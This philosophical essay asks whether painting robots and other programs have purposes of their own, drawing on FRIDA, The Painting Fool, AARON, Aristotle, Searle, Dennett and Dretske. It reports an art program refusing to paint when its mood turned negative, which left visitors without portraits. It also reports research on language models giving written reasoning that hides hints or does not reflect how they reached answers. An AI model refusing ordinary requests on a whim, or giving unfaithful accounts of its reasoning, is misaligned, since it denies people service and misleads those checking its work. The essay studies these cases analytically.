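In a survey of painting robots, *IMPASTO* (2026) describes AARON as "open-loop" and contrasts it with newer robots that use a camera to correct their painting. But not every robot with a camera uses it this way. *The Painting Fool Sees! New Projects with the Automated Painter*, by Colton, Halskov and colleagues, mentions Paul, a portrait-drawing robot built by Patrick Tresset. Paul appears to keep looking at its sitter, but this is only for entertainment, and it doesn't use its vision system again after the first photograph.

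FRIDA, a Carnegie Mellon University robot arm with a brush and a camera, uses what it sees. In *FRIDA*, Schaldenbrand, McCann and Oh (2022) set out to model two features of human painting that they took from Hertzmann's essay: painters have rather general goals, and they adapt as they go.

Before it paints, FRIDA makes some random strokes to learn what its brush does. It describes the shape of a stroke by its length, how much it bends, and how hard the brush presses, and a small neural network learns to predict from these values how the stroke will look. After about a hundred strokes, more practice improves the predictions only slightly. A user then supplies a goal, which can be a picture, a sketch or a phrase such as "two soldiers from different countries dancing".

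FRIDA starts with a plan made of random strokes and simulates the picture they would produce. For a phrase, it scores the result with CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained to match images with descriptions. If $r(p)$ is the simulated picture for plan $p$, and $t$ is the phrase, the score is

$$\ell(p)=1-\cos\big(I(r(p)),\,T(t)\big)$$

where $I$ and $T$ turn the picture and the phrase into lists of numbers. The score gets lower as the two lists point in more similar directions. FRIDA adjusts the strokes to lower it, paints the first batch, and photographs the canvas. It then simulates the remaining strokes on top of the photograph and adjusts them again. So it compares the user's goal with the picture it predicts, given what is on the canvas, and can respond to a misplaced stroke before the painting is finished.

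In one test, FRIDA painted a dancing Einstein in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, once revising its plan as it went and once keeping to its original plan. Schaldenbrand and colleagues measured how far the plan moved from the original in each case. Without replanning, the difference grew steadily as real strokes replaced simulated ones. With replanning it grew more, which they take as a sign of adaptation. This shows that the photographs affected the strokes, but not that they improved the painting. Showing that would require comparing how close each finished canvas came to the goal.

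Their survey tested the scoring and not the photographs, so it doesn't settle this. The 103 participants compared pairs of simulated paintings. One painting in each pair was made by matching a target picture's colours point by point, and the other by matching features that CLIP extracts from the target. Participants chose the CLIP version 73.3% of the time when asked which looked more like the target, and 68.3% when asked which better captured its high-level ideas.

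FRIDA clearly compares its work with a represented aim, but it does much less to find out why something went wrong. During set-up it paints sixteen dots, photographs them, and works out how far its brush lands from where it should, but its designers had already chosen that error for it to look for. It has no record of how much paint is on the brush, so if a stroke comes out pale, it can plan another on top but can't conclude that the brush is dry.

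Schaldenbrand and colleagues say that FRIDA reassesses its goals as it paints, but in their published algorithm only the strokes change once painting starts. The target and the scoring stay the same. They accept that their system adapts in a far more limited way than the painters Hertzmann describes. FRIDA also stops when it has used up its planned strokes, whether or not the picture is good enough. In the hammering example, this would be like stopping after ten blows no matter how far in the nail was.

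### The Painting Fool marks its own work

The Painting Fool is a program that Simon Colton began in 2001 and hopes people will one day take seriously as an artist. In July 2013 it painted visitors to a gallery in Paris. Colton and Ventura, in *You Can't Know my Mind*, describe the procedure:

1. The program analyses articles from *The Guardian* and sets its "mood" from how upbeat or downbeat ten recent ones are. If the mood is very negative, it refuses to paint.
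2. It picks an adjective to suit the mood, such as "bright" or "bleary", and asks the sitter for a matching expression.
3. It applies one of a thousand image filters to the sitter's photograph, adds an abstract background, and stores the result as its "conception" of the portrait.
4. It paints the portrait on screen in simulated pencil, pastel or paint.
5. A neural network for the chosen adjective scores the conception and the portrait, and the program prints a verdict on the back of the portrait.

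Colton recalls in *The Painting Fool* that some important visitors went without a portrait because of the refusals. The program's verdict on its portrait is more relevant here. The program divides the network's score for the portrait, $O_p$, by its score for the conception, $O_c$. A ratio between 95% and 105% is satisfactory, above 105% is a success, and above 110% is a great achievement, with similar bands for failures.

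This is an odd way to compare a portrait with a conception, because a portrait that looks nothing like the conception will still count as a great achievement if it is bleary enough. A poor conception also makes success easier. If the conception scores 0.50 and the portrait 0.56, the ratio is 112%. If both score 0.90, the portrait is only satisfactory, though it is much blearier by the network's measure. So the aim is for the portrait to be at least as bleary as the conception, and preferably blearier.

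The program made more than a hundred portraits that week. Colton and Ventura describe one in detail, which turned out exactly as bleary as its conception, but they give no tally of successes and failures. They say the program learned to use pencils for bleary or monochrome portraits and paints for busy or patterned ones. They didn't test whether visitors would have chosen the same adjectives. *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project* (Colton and Pérez Ferrer, 2026) reports that the program went on to paint over 300 portraits at the Science Museum in London in 2015, but we can't judge from the number of portraits whether its verdicts were right.

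The verdict also came too late to improve the portrait it was about, so by Frankfurt's standard the program wasn't guiding that portrait towards bleariness while painting it. But it did use the verdict to change the odds of choosing each style next time. When its mood was "reflective", it went back to an adjective that it had failed to convey and tried another style. It was therefore pursuing an aim across a series of portraits. However, it could attribute a failure only to its choice of style, even if the actual cause was something else, such as a sitter's bright scarf in a portrait meant to be gloomy.

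The program later began checking its work during the painting. For a portrait of the researcher Geraint Wiggins, it divided a photograph into 150 regions and lines. It tried ten styles on each, scored the results with 65 adjective networks, and kept the style whose scores were closest to those of the same part of the photograph. Colton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data showing this is a good way to choose styles. Even so, the program is clearly comparing its work with an aim while it can still change the work, at least region by region.

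### Whose idea of "bleary"?

The networks that judged these portraits were trained on labels from volunteers, who had described pictures on a website with whatever adjectives seemed to fit. At one count there were about 2,500 pictures and 33,000 labels, roughly half of which marked an adjective as not applying. Each network receives 102 measurements of a picture's colour, light, texture and shape, and in effect predicts whether a viewer would use its adjective. The researchers started with 236 networks and kept 65, dropping those whose scores hardly varied and any that were obviously wrong, such as a network for "red" that scored a green picture higher than a red one.

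The Painting Fool therefore applies the volunteers' standard, as corrected by the researchers. FRIDA applies the user's words, as interpreted by networks trained on other people's captions. In both cases the standard affects what the program does, whereas the chequerboard has no effect on how the neighbour rule operates.

A human painter also learns what "bleary" means from other people, so borrowing the standard can't by itself prevent a program from aiming at it. But she might decide that a portrait everyone calls bleary is only blurred, or lose interest in bleariness. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) argued that automated painters should ultimately develop their own aesthetic, and that fixed measures of quality are inappropriate for visual art. The Paris program could change its adjective only when the news changed its mood or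 when it returned to an earlier failure. It had no way to reject a network's standard for the adjective. If the network for "red" had still scored green highest, the program would have painted a green portrait and reported a great success.

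## Deliberate choice: selecting for a reason

The Painting Fool tried ten styles on part of a portrait and kept the one closest to the photograph, so it seemed to be choosing. Someone could accept that planning and correcting are only mechanical and still hold that a system acts for a purpose when it weighs alternatives and selects one for a reason.

### Choosing and merely acting

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, treats choice as a kind of voluntary action. An act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and he knows the circumstances, such as what he is doing and to whom. Children and animals act voluntarily in this sense, but Aristotle denies that they choose. He also says what people do on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen. Since he thinks swallows build their nests for a purpose, he can't regard deliberate choice as necessary for having one.

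Choosing also differs from wanting. People can wish for immortality but can't choose it, because it isn't in their power. A man who gives in to temptation acts from appetite and against his choice. Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". Someone who chooses wants an end, works out how to reach it, and then wants to do what she has settled on.

In Aristotle's account of deliberation, a doctor takes the goal of healing for granted and asks what would bring it about. If several things would, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring that about, and continues backwards until he reaches something he can do now, which he does first. Similarly, a painter who wants a dark sky by evening may reason that it needs two coats and that the first must dry before the second, so she should start with the sky.

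Deliberation starts from an end, so a system needs an end before it can deliberate. This makes it hard to argue that choice gives a program a purpose it would otherwise lack, but the program's choices could still be good evidence that it has one.

To show that a system chose deliberately, we would have to show four things:

1. It represented at least two options.
2. It compared them.
3. A reason decided between them, meaning something that favours one option in the light of an end.
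4. It would have selected differently if the reason had been different.

On the five-by-five sheet, one chequerboard has thirteen black squares and the other has twelve. Suppose a program counts both and draws the second because it uses less ink. If we told the program that the customer pays by the black square, it should switch to the first. Another program might always draw the second board because it comes first in its files. Its sheets would look the same, but its choice would not depend on ink or payment.

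A completely predictable program can meet the fourth condition, because the condition doesn't require that the program could have done something else with everything exactly the same. Randomness doesn't help a program meet it, because a program that counts the squares and then ignores the result one time in ten is only responding less reliably to its reason.

### Two sides or three

AARON made many of its selections by chance. When it drew a closed loop in 1979, it gave the loop two sides 50% of the time and three sides 32% of the time. It also chose the loop's proportions at random, with half falling between 1:4 and 1:6 and 12% between 3:4 and 7:8. For some values, rules set an upper and a lower limit based on the state of the drawing, and the program then took any value in between.

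Many visitors assumed that a machine either does exactly what its programmer tells it or acts at random. Cohen replied that randomness is never absolute. He called a choice random if nobody could predict it from earlier choices, but a random whole number is still a whole number and not "a cow or a color". When he added a new decision to AARON, he usually started with wide limits and narrowed them until the range was quite small.

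Cohen thought artists work in the same way. "Let's try x" is a powerful rule in art, he says, provided that x comes from a tightly restricted set. Leonardo recommended throwing a dirty sponge at a clean panel to start a painting, and Cohen suspects that Leonardo became quite good at it. Chance saves an artist from having to invent constantly, and the unexpected combinations it produces make him pay more attention. Cohen admits that this second benefit matters less for AARON, whose attention is "absolute" anyway, but he says the constant small variations also help convince viewers that an intelligent process is at work. Their effect on viewers is not evidence that the program is intelligent.

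According to Cohen, the artist also follows a rule to define a space in which any choice will do as well as any other. If he is right, AARON had no reason to prefer two sides to three on a given occasion. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, calls this kind of selection picking rather than choosing. Someone who takes one of several identical sweets from a bowl has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take that particular one. She quotes Leibniz, who held that there can be no choice between things that are "absolutely indifferent", because a choice needs a reason. *The Concept of Picking* adds that when reasons don't settle the selection, the agent has to rely on some cause unrelated to them. It distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and AARON's random numbers are closer to the lottery.

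If two sides and three sides were equally good, one presumably came up more often because Cohen cared about the mixture. A gardener who wants mostly poppies can scatter mixed seed and have a reason for the mixture without having a reason for the particular poppy that comes up by the gate. Similarly, the 50% and the 32% affect what hundreds of AARON's figures are like, but they aren't a reason for a simple loop in this corner of this drawing.

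The rules that set the limits look more promising, because they respond to the drawing. So does the rule that made AARON close a figure after several open ones. If those earlier figures had been closed, the rule wouldn't have applied and the result would have been different.

But nothing in the rule makes open figures count in favour of a closed one. Cohen had noticed that closed forms have a special authority in a picture, perhaps because they seem to refer to objects, and that open lines near them recede into a sort of connective tissue. If he had changed his mind about this, he could have rewritten the rule, but until he did, the program would have gone on closing figures, because its rule had no connection to what closed figures were for. Cohen says that more sophisticated rules for setting limits would imply a judgement of the task, which AARON couldn't make.

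The Painting Fool does better here. It compares ten actual results and chooses between them based on the photograph. Given a different photograph or scoring method, it would select different styles.

### Would it act if the result were guaranteed?

Aristotle's account requires an end, but a program's selections don't always show which of their results is the end. A program that paints a red patch may balance the picture, cover a stain and empty a pot of paint. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal way to tell which of these results the program intended. It builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018).

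In its simplest form, their definition is that an agent intended to cause outcome $o$ with action $a$ if another action $a'$ would be just as good for the agent as $a$, were $a'$ guaranteed to cause $o$ too. For example, suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurers were going to pay him anyway, he would have no wish to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it if someone were going to destroy the car anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

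The full definition covers agents that act for several reasons or under uncertainty. An agent following policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome in a given situation if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes $Y$, and for each outcome in $Y$ there is a set of possible situations in which we hold it fixed. For the outcome in question, that set includes the given situation. Together, these sets of situations are $W$.
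2. The agent could have followed some other policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\Big]$$

3. No smaller set of outcomes or situations would satisfy the second condition.

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ turned out, in the situations in $W$, as they would have under $\pi$.

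Suppose a program can either add a red patch to a lopsided picture or stop. Adding the patch would balance the picture, which is worth 10 to the program, and empty the red pot, which is worth −2, for a total of 8. Stopping is worth 0, so the program adds the patch. To find out what it intended, we work out what stopping would be worth if it also produced some of the same results.

| Guaranteed even if the program stops | Value of stopping | At least as good as painting (8)? |
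|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| A balanced picture | 10 | Yes |
| An empty pot | −2 | No |
| Both | 8 | Yes, but balance alone was enough |

The program therefore intended to balance the picture but did not intend to empty the pot, although it foresaw both. The third condition is needed because of the last row. If every result of an action is guaranteed, the alternative is always equally good, so without that condition every side effect would count as intended.

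If the patch also covered a stain, and covering the stain was worth 5, painting would be worth 13. Stopping would be worth 10 if balance were guaranteed anyway, 5 if the stain were covered anyway, and 15 if both were. Neither result alone would make stopping as good as painting, but both together would, so the program intended the two together.

The definition also gives a sensible result for picking. If AARON valued a two-sided loop and a three-sided loop equally, the inequality would already hold with nothing guaranteed. The smallest set would then be empty, so AARON wouldn't have intended the loop to have two sides rather than three. It might still have intended to draw a loop rather than nothing. This example is hypothetical, since AARON's rule stored percentages, not values.

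Ward and colleagues show that under their definition, an agent can't intend something it believes it can't affect. They argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gets this wrong. For example, a program that recommends videos might earn a point whenever the user watches one. It is most certain to earn the point if the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only in the case where he falls asleep.

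All this assumes that we know what the agent values and how it thinks its actions cause their results, which we don't for most trained systems. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version: a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does once we guarantee that outcome, again taking the smallest set that makes a difference. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what is best by its own utility, however we alter its surroundings, and departs from its alternative only when that gives it strictly higher utility.

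We can try this on the chequerboard programs by giving them a sheet with the finished board already on it. The neighbour-rule program makes exactly the same pen movements as on a clean sheet. So does the stored-list program, which never reads the sheet. By this test, the stored-list program doesn't intend a chequerboard, even though it has a plan for one. The program that could switch boards detects that the sheet is finished and stops.

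But a thermostat also passes, because it leaves the heating off if the sun has warmed the room. So does the lookup table that copies the board-switching program's every move. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural version can apply to a very wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Someone who thinks purpose depends on inner process will want the version with utilities, and evidence that the program uses them.

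They also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, it told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to make him seek help. In a game where its goal was to make the user say "banana", it stopped hinting once he said the word, but kept hinting if he said "apple". When told that he would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first steered him towards "monkey".

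The test worked less well in another example. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. The test requires the agent's goals and understanding of the situation to stay the same while one result changes, which is hard to ensure when the only way to guarantee a result is to mention it.

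These were also only a few illustrative exchanges with a model that newer ones surpassed long ago. The "apple" reply was a useful check that not every change to the conversation changes the model's behaviour. More such checks would make the other results more convincing.

### Reasons given in words

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If a program wrote that it had chosen blue to balance the red, we would still need to test that claim. An explanation can be fluent and wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was.

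One way to check is to put a hint about the answer in a question and see whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that in earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could affect the answer without changing the stated reasoning.

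Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. Researchers ask for the answer before the model has reasoned, insert a mistake, or reword the steps. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the written steps probably weren't producing it. It is unclear whether larger models do better. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* summarises one set of these experiments as showing that they generally do, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that larger models do worse.

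Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports findings from 2025 that written reasoning tends to be truthful when the model needs it to get the answer, though a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues found that models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were much more truthful than ordinary models, but the experiment tried only one sort of hint, on one multiple-choice exam. Most of this research concerns questions with a correct answer, so we can only guess how far it applies to a choice of colour.

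*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists four requirements for a truthful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. For the program that says it chose blue to balance the red, this would mean roughly that the red influenced the choice, that the program would have chosen differently without the red, that it hasn't left out anything equally important, and that it hasn't added anything false. We could test causal dependence by removing the red. *Position* (2026) uses a similar method, in which researchers change the factor that a model called decisive and see whether the model behaves as its explanation implies.

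A system that explains its choice falsely may still have had a reason, but we can't learn that reason by asking. A true explanation may also fail to give a reason. If AARON had printed "this loop has two sides because the random number was below 50", the statement could have met all four requirements and accurately reported the cause, even though the number didn't count in favour of drawing two sides. To give a reason, an explanation must also connect the cause to an end, as one that cites balance does if the program is trying to make a balanced picture.

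### Choosing the criteria

So far, the program has only selected a means to a fixed end. Harold Cohen came to think that a creative program would have to do more. In 1999 he said that a program's creativity is ultimately limited by "its ability to modify its own criteria", not its ability to modify its own code, as his son Paul Cohen quotes him in an essay for Right Click Save.

A program could easily change the 50% in its own loop rule to 40%, but it would do so based on some measure, such as how varied its figures were. Unless it could also revise that measure, someone else would have decided what counts as an improvement. In 1976 Harold Cohen wrote that AARON played the legal moves of its game without developing the game. He later doubted he could teach it to judge its pictures as he did, because he could see the images and AARON had only the numbers that produced them. Paul Cohen thinks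 machine learning has since made that problem easier, but he knows of no program that revises its own criteria the way his father wanted.

*Playing By the Rules* (2018) objects to Harold Cohen's earlier suggestion that a newer program might be creative because it could modify itself. A program also follows rules when it modifies itself, the paper argues, so it is hard to see what difference this makes. The same objection applies to a program that changes its criteria. Suppose it replaces its preference for balance with a preference for crowding. If it does this for a reason, it needs a further criterion by which crowding is better. If it chose that criterion for a reason too, it needed another. The series either never ends or stops at a criterion that the program didn't choose for a reason.

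Aristotle saw that deliberation has to stop somewhere, because otherwise it would go on to infinity. He says this about particular facts, such as whether a loaf is properly baked, which we simply perceive. But in his example of the doctor, deliberation also stops at the goal, since the doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal.

People don't escape the regress either. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean knowingly making an irrevocable decision that will change one's own beliefs and values. Her examples include a gifted young person deciding between life as a concert pianist and life as a mathematician. She argues that the usual idea of rational decision is inadequate for such cases. One difficulty is that the young person can weigh the two lives only by her current values, and each life may leave her with values that make the other look worse.

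More often, people's values change without their deciding to change them. Ullmann-Margalit says that every choice changes us slightly and that these changes add up. In a conversion, the person typically feels that there is no alternative, and causes and motives have more influence than reasons. Nobody would have a purpose of their own if that required choosing it by criteria they had also chosen.

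Humans can meet a weaker demand, which is to revise any criterion in the light of others they hold at the time. Hertzmann gave up realism halfway through his watercolour because he still wanted a good picture. On another day, he might reconsider what makes a picture good. He always takes something for granted, but it needn't be the same thing each time. Harold Cohen's wording is compatible with this, since in 2001 he asked whether *enough* of the chain of criteria could be inside a program, not whether all of it could.

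A program might similarly start with preferences for balance, variety and open space, reduce its preference for balance because the pictures were becoming too alike, and later revise its preference for variety because the sheets were too full. Its use of rules is not an objection in itself, since we haven't shown that people do this without rules. To check that the program was really revising its preferences, we could change one of them and see whether it revised the others differently.

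Even so, this is a requirement for creativity or self-direction rather than for purpose. Aristotle's doctor prescribes a drug to heal, even if he has never asked himself why he heals people.

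## Whether the purpose belongs to the program or to its maker

Someone can accept that a program plans, checks its work against an aim and selects for a reason, and still say that the purpose belongs to whoever built it. The program that switched between two chequerboards was drawing a chequerboard because a programmer wanted one. On this view, its purpose is derived from the programmer's, just as a hammer's purpose is derived from people's.

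### From "given by another" to "not its own"

The objection has two premises:

1. The program pursues its goal only because a maker or user gave it that goal.
2. If something pursues a goal only because another gave it the goal, the goal is the other's and not its own.
3. Therefore, the program's goal is not its own.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defends a view close to this. She accepts that an AI system may set some goals for itself, but says these are sub-goals of a higher goal that its designers chose. "Draw board B" would be one, since the program adopted it only to get a chequerboard. She thinks organisms are different because survival and reproduction are goals of their own. Even if scientists made artificial organisms that could breed, she would explain the offspring by the aims of the research project, since breeding might have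 been cheaper than building each generation from scratch. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, likewise deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they work within pre-programmed objectives.

Helliwell (2022), in *Art-ificial*, shows how much a system would have to do to escape the objection. She uses the philosopher Pim Haselager's definition of an autonomous agent as one that makes its own choices "instead of following goals set by other agents", and sorts AI art systems into five levels. At the fourth level, a system sets some sub-goals, such as the criteria for judging its pictures. It would decide to make art in the first place only at the fifth level, which she says no system had reached.

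The weak step is premise 2. A sign painter teaches her daughter the trade because she wants someone to take over the shop. The daughter grows up wanting to paint good signs, and would never have wanted this otherwise. Her mother gave her the goal, but it is still the daughter's. A defender of premise 2 could reply that the daughter can examine the goal and reject it. But then the goal is hers because she can reject it, and its origin is irrelevant. People also have goals they can't reject. Hunger evolved by natural selection, and a hungry man can't argue himself out of it, yet he looks for food for his own sake.

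Neither case matches a program exactly. The mother influenced someone who already had aims, and natural selection has no aims to pass on, whereas a programmer deliberately gives a goal to something that had none. A sheepdog is a closer match. Farmers bred its ancestors to herd and trained it for their own ends, and it presumably can't reflect on whether herding is worthwhile, but it still wants to herd. Herding serves both the farmer's purpose and the dog's, so a goal that comes from someone else can also be one's own.

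This doesn't affect Popa's main concern, responsibility. Her example is software that monitors people's mental health and errs towards overestimating their risk of self-harm. If it fails someone, she wants to trace the responsibility to the designers, and perhaps to the medical staff who thought it suitable for that patient. A farmer may likewise have to answer for a dog that chases a neighbour's sheep, even though it was the dog that wanted to chase them.

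Premise 1 is also less simple than it looks, because "the maker's purpose" may not refer to any single purpose. In October 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, an image from a neural network, for $432,500. McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, explain that the Paris group who sold it had relied largely on code by a 19-year-old, Robbie Barrat, who had used a method by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. In this method, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them apart from the training pictures. If the first network had a goal, it was to fool the second, and probably nobody involved wanted that for its own sake, though this doesn't make the goal the network's own.

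Pearson and colleagues argue that the intentions behind AI art don't all belong to people, because the programmers and users can't envision what the system will produce. But a maker can intend a kind of picture without foreseeing a particular one, as with Moura's robots. The fact that no person intended a detail also doesn't show that the program intended it.

Deciding who deserves credit for the picture also doesn't settle whether the program has a purpose of its own. In *Can Computers Create Art?*, Hertzmann (2018) argues that art is something people make as social agents, for other people, and that computer-generated art belongs to the humans behind it. He compares crediting a computer with art to giving presents to a coffee maker. He may be right about authorship, but people usually credit a building to its architect even though the bricklayers also act on purpose.

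The board-switching program would keep working towards its chequerboard even if its programmer died, whereas nothing in a hammer would keep working towards driving nails if everyone forgot what hammers were for. But this difference can't be enough to make the purpose the program's own, because the neighbour-rule program and a clock would also keep running without their makers. Philosophers disagree about what else a system needs.

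### A ledger in the Chinese room

John Searle thought that running a program isn't enough for understanding, no matter who made the program. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that would convince them he knew the language, though he understands none of it. Searle argues that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and that the symbols have meaning only for the people outside the room.

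In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) argue that if the symbols an art program manipulates mean nothing to it, the program can't have goals that are meaningful from its own point of view.

Suppose Searle is in the room with the rules of the planning chequerboard program, written with code numbers for the squares and colours. He fills in a ledger of sixty-four entries, then sends out one coded message for each black square. If he follows the neighbour rule instead, he sends out the same messages without keeping a ledger. Even with the ledger, he doesn't know that he is producing a chequerboard. For all he knows, it records which seats are sold in a small theatre. So on Searle's view, the plan doesn't give the program a purpose. With either program, the purpose belongs to the people who use it.

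One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole might understand what he doesn't. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Another reply is that the program might understand if it were put in a robot, where cameras and motors would connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle said the cameras would only supply more symbols.

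The robot reply seems stronger when applied to drawing. Once the ledger steers a pen, it is no longer equally good as a record of theatre seats, because changing an entry changes a particular mark on the paper, however users read the ledger. Searle could accept that the entries cause the marks and still deny that they mean anything to the program, but he would then need to explain what a brain adds. He says that brains have the causal powers to produce understanding, without saying which powers these are.

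### A drinks machine in Panama

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, assume that it will work as designed, or work out what would be rational for it to do given certain beliefs and goals. He calls the last the intentional stance, and holds that anything we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and goals, with nothing further to find. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a description can work even for a thermostat, without any evidence of an inner life.

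In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses this test for minimal goals and says that a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. A chess program passes if we can predict its moves better by supposing that it is trying to take the queen. Dung adds that these goals aren't only an observer's interpretation, because the patterns in behaviour are objective.

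Dennett's argument about derived purposes starts with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight. The internal state that used to signal a quarter now signals a quarter-balboa, only because the machine's owners have a new use for it. Searle would agree that a machine's states get their meaning from its users, but Dennett thinks the same is true, in a way, of people.

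Dennett imagines someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen inside a robot. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years. Its builder can't foresee what it will meet, so it needs to form its own plans and perhaps make deals with other robots. It might even come to neglect the sleeper. All its goals derive from the builder's wish to survive. But natural selection produced human bodies in a similar way, as vehicles that preserve genes, so if the robot's goals are second-hand, ours are too.

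Searle's side can reasonably answer that natural selection doesn't want anything. The builder had a purpose to pass on, but genes have none, so humans can't have borrowed their purposes from genes. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind. But if real purposes can come from a process that had none, they don't have to come from someone who already had them. It would then be strange if a programmer's having a purpose prevented the program from having one of its own.

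For Dennett, a plan matters only through its effect on behaviour. If we predict that the stored-list program and the neighbour-rule program will each do whatever results in a chequerboard, the prediction fails for both when there is a stray mark. The same prediction works for the program that switched boards, but it works just as well for a lookup table compiled from that program. This kind of prediction also works for the local rule that regrows a lizard, since a missing piece usually grows back. So Dennett's test groups the lizard rule with the flexible planner and excludes the stored-list program, even though that program has a plan.

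Dung thinks there is more to agency than predictability. He gives more credit to a system that represents how good various outcomes are and separately represents which actions lead to them. A system that acts from habit has learned only which action is rewarded in which situation. Experimenters can distinguish the two by training an animal to work for some food and then making the food unappealing. If the animal immediately works less, before trying the action again, the outcome was guiding it. Planning is another of Dung's five dimensions of agency, but a system gets credit for it only if it has learned which means lead to which ends. On this account, the Sokoban network gets credit for planning because it learned to push boxes by practice, while the hand-written planner gets none.

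### How an inner state gets its job

Fred Dretske had already made learning the deciding factor. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asks why an inner state causes one movement and not another. When a dog hears a tin opener and runs to the kitchen, the sound is what Dretske calls the triggering cause of its running. The structuring cause is the dog's history of hearing that sound before dinner, which explains why the sound now makes it run. The dog's inner state came to cause running because it indicates that food is coming. The habit also formed because running got the dog food, which gives us a reason to say that the dog runs for the sake of food.

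A thermostat's metal strip also indicates the temperature, and it controls the heating because of what it indicates. But an engineer noticed this and connected the strip to the heating, so what the strip indicates explains what the engineer did. Dretske also excludes pure instinct. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. Natural selection explains why such moths exist, but nothing in an individual moth's life connected the signal from its ears to the dive. Dretske is therefore much stricter than Dennett, and would also exclude a swallow's nest-building if it were entirely instinctive.

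By the same reasoning, AARON's purpose belongs to Cohen, just as the thermostat's belongs to its designer. AARON recorded on a grid which parts of the sheet were occupied and used this record to place new figures elsewhere. Cohen wrote that rule because he knew what the record showed. Likewise, he had the program use a stick figure to settle a pose because he knew what the stick figure showed. More planning of this kind wouldn't give AARON a purpose of its own, because Cohen's reasons would also explain why the added plans guided the drawing.

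In the Sokoban network, the states that represent a box's route came to control the player's moves during training because this helped to solve puzzles. Nobody built that connection in by hand. The designers did choose what to reward, but that alone doesn't make the purpose theirs, since a person who trains a dog also chooses what to reward, and the dog still has purposes of its own.

It is debatable whether training is part of a network's own history or part of its manufacture. Training resembles learning in that it changes one network over time, whereas natural selection replaces some individuals with others. But many networks stop changing once people start to use them, and they learned everything while engineers controlled their inputs. Human learning is not so different, since someone who learned to read as a child may never get better at it afterwards.

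Copies are a harder problem. If we copy the trained network's file to another computer, the copy has never learned anything, though it makes the same plans and moves. Dretske could say that it inherits its history from the original. But if the same numbers had come about by accident, he would have to say the resulting network had no purposes. Many people would find it hard to believe that two identical networks could differ in this way.

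His account can also apply differently to different parts of the same program. Colton wrote The Painting Fool's procedures, but the program changed its odds of choosing pencil or paint according to how earlier portraits had scored. This small part of its behaviour comes closer to meeting Dretske's condition than AARON's planning of figures does. The lizard's rule may meet it too, if some of the numbers that cells pass around indicate damage and training connected them to regrowth because they do. So on this view, a system that follows local rules might have purposes while a hand-written planner has none.

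### Something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the cybernetic account of the torpedo for confusing serving a purpose with having one. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he bases purpose on metabolism. An organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing, whereas a stone can exist without doing anything. Things can therefore go well or badly for the organism itself, but not for a torpedo, which loses nothing if it misses its ship.

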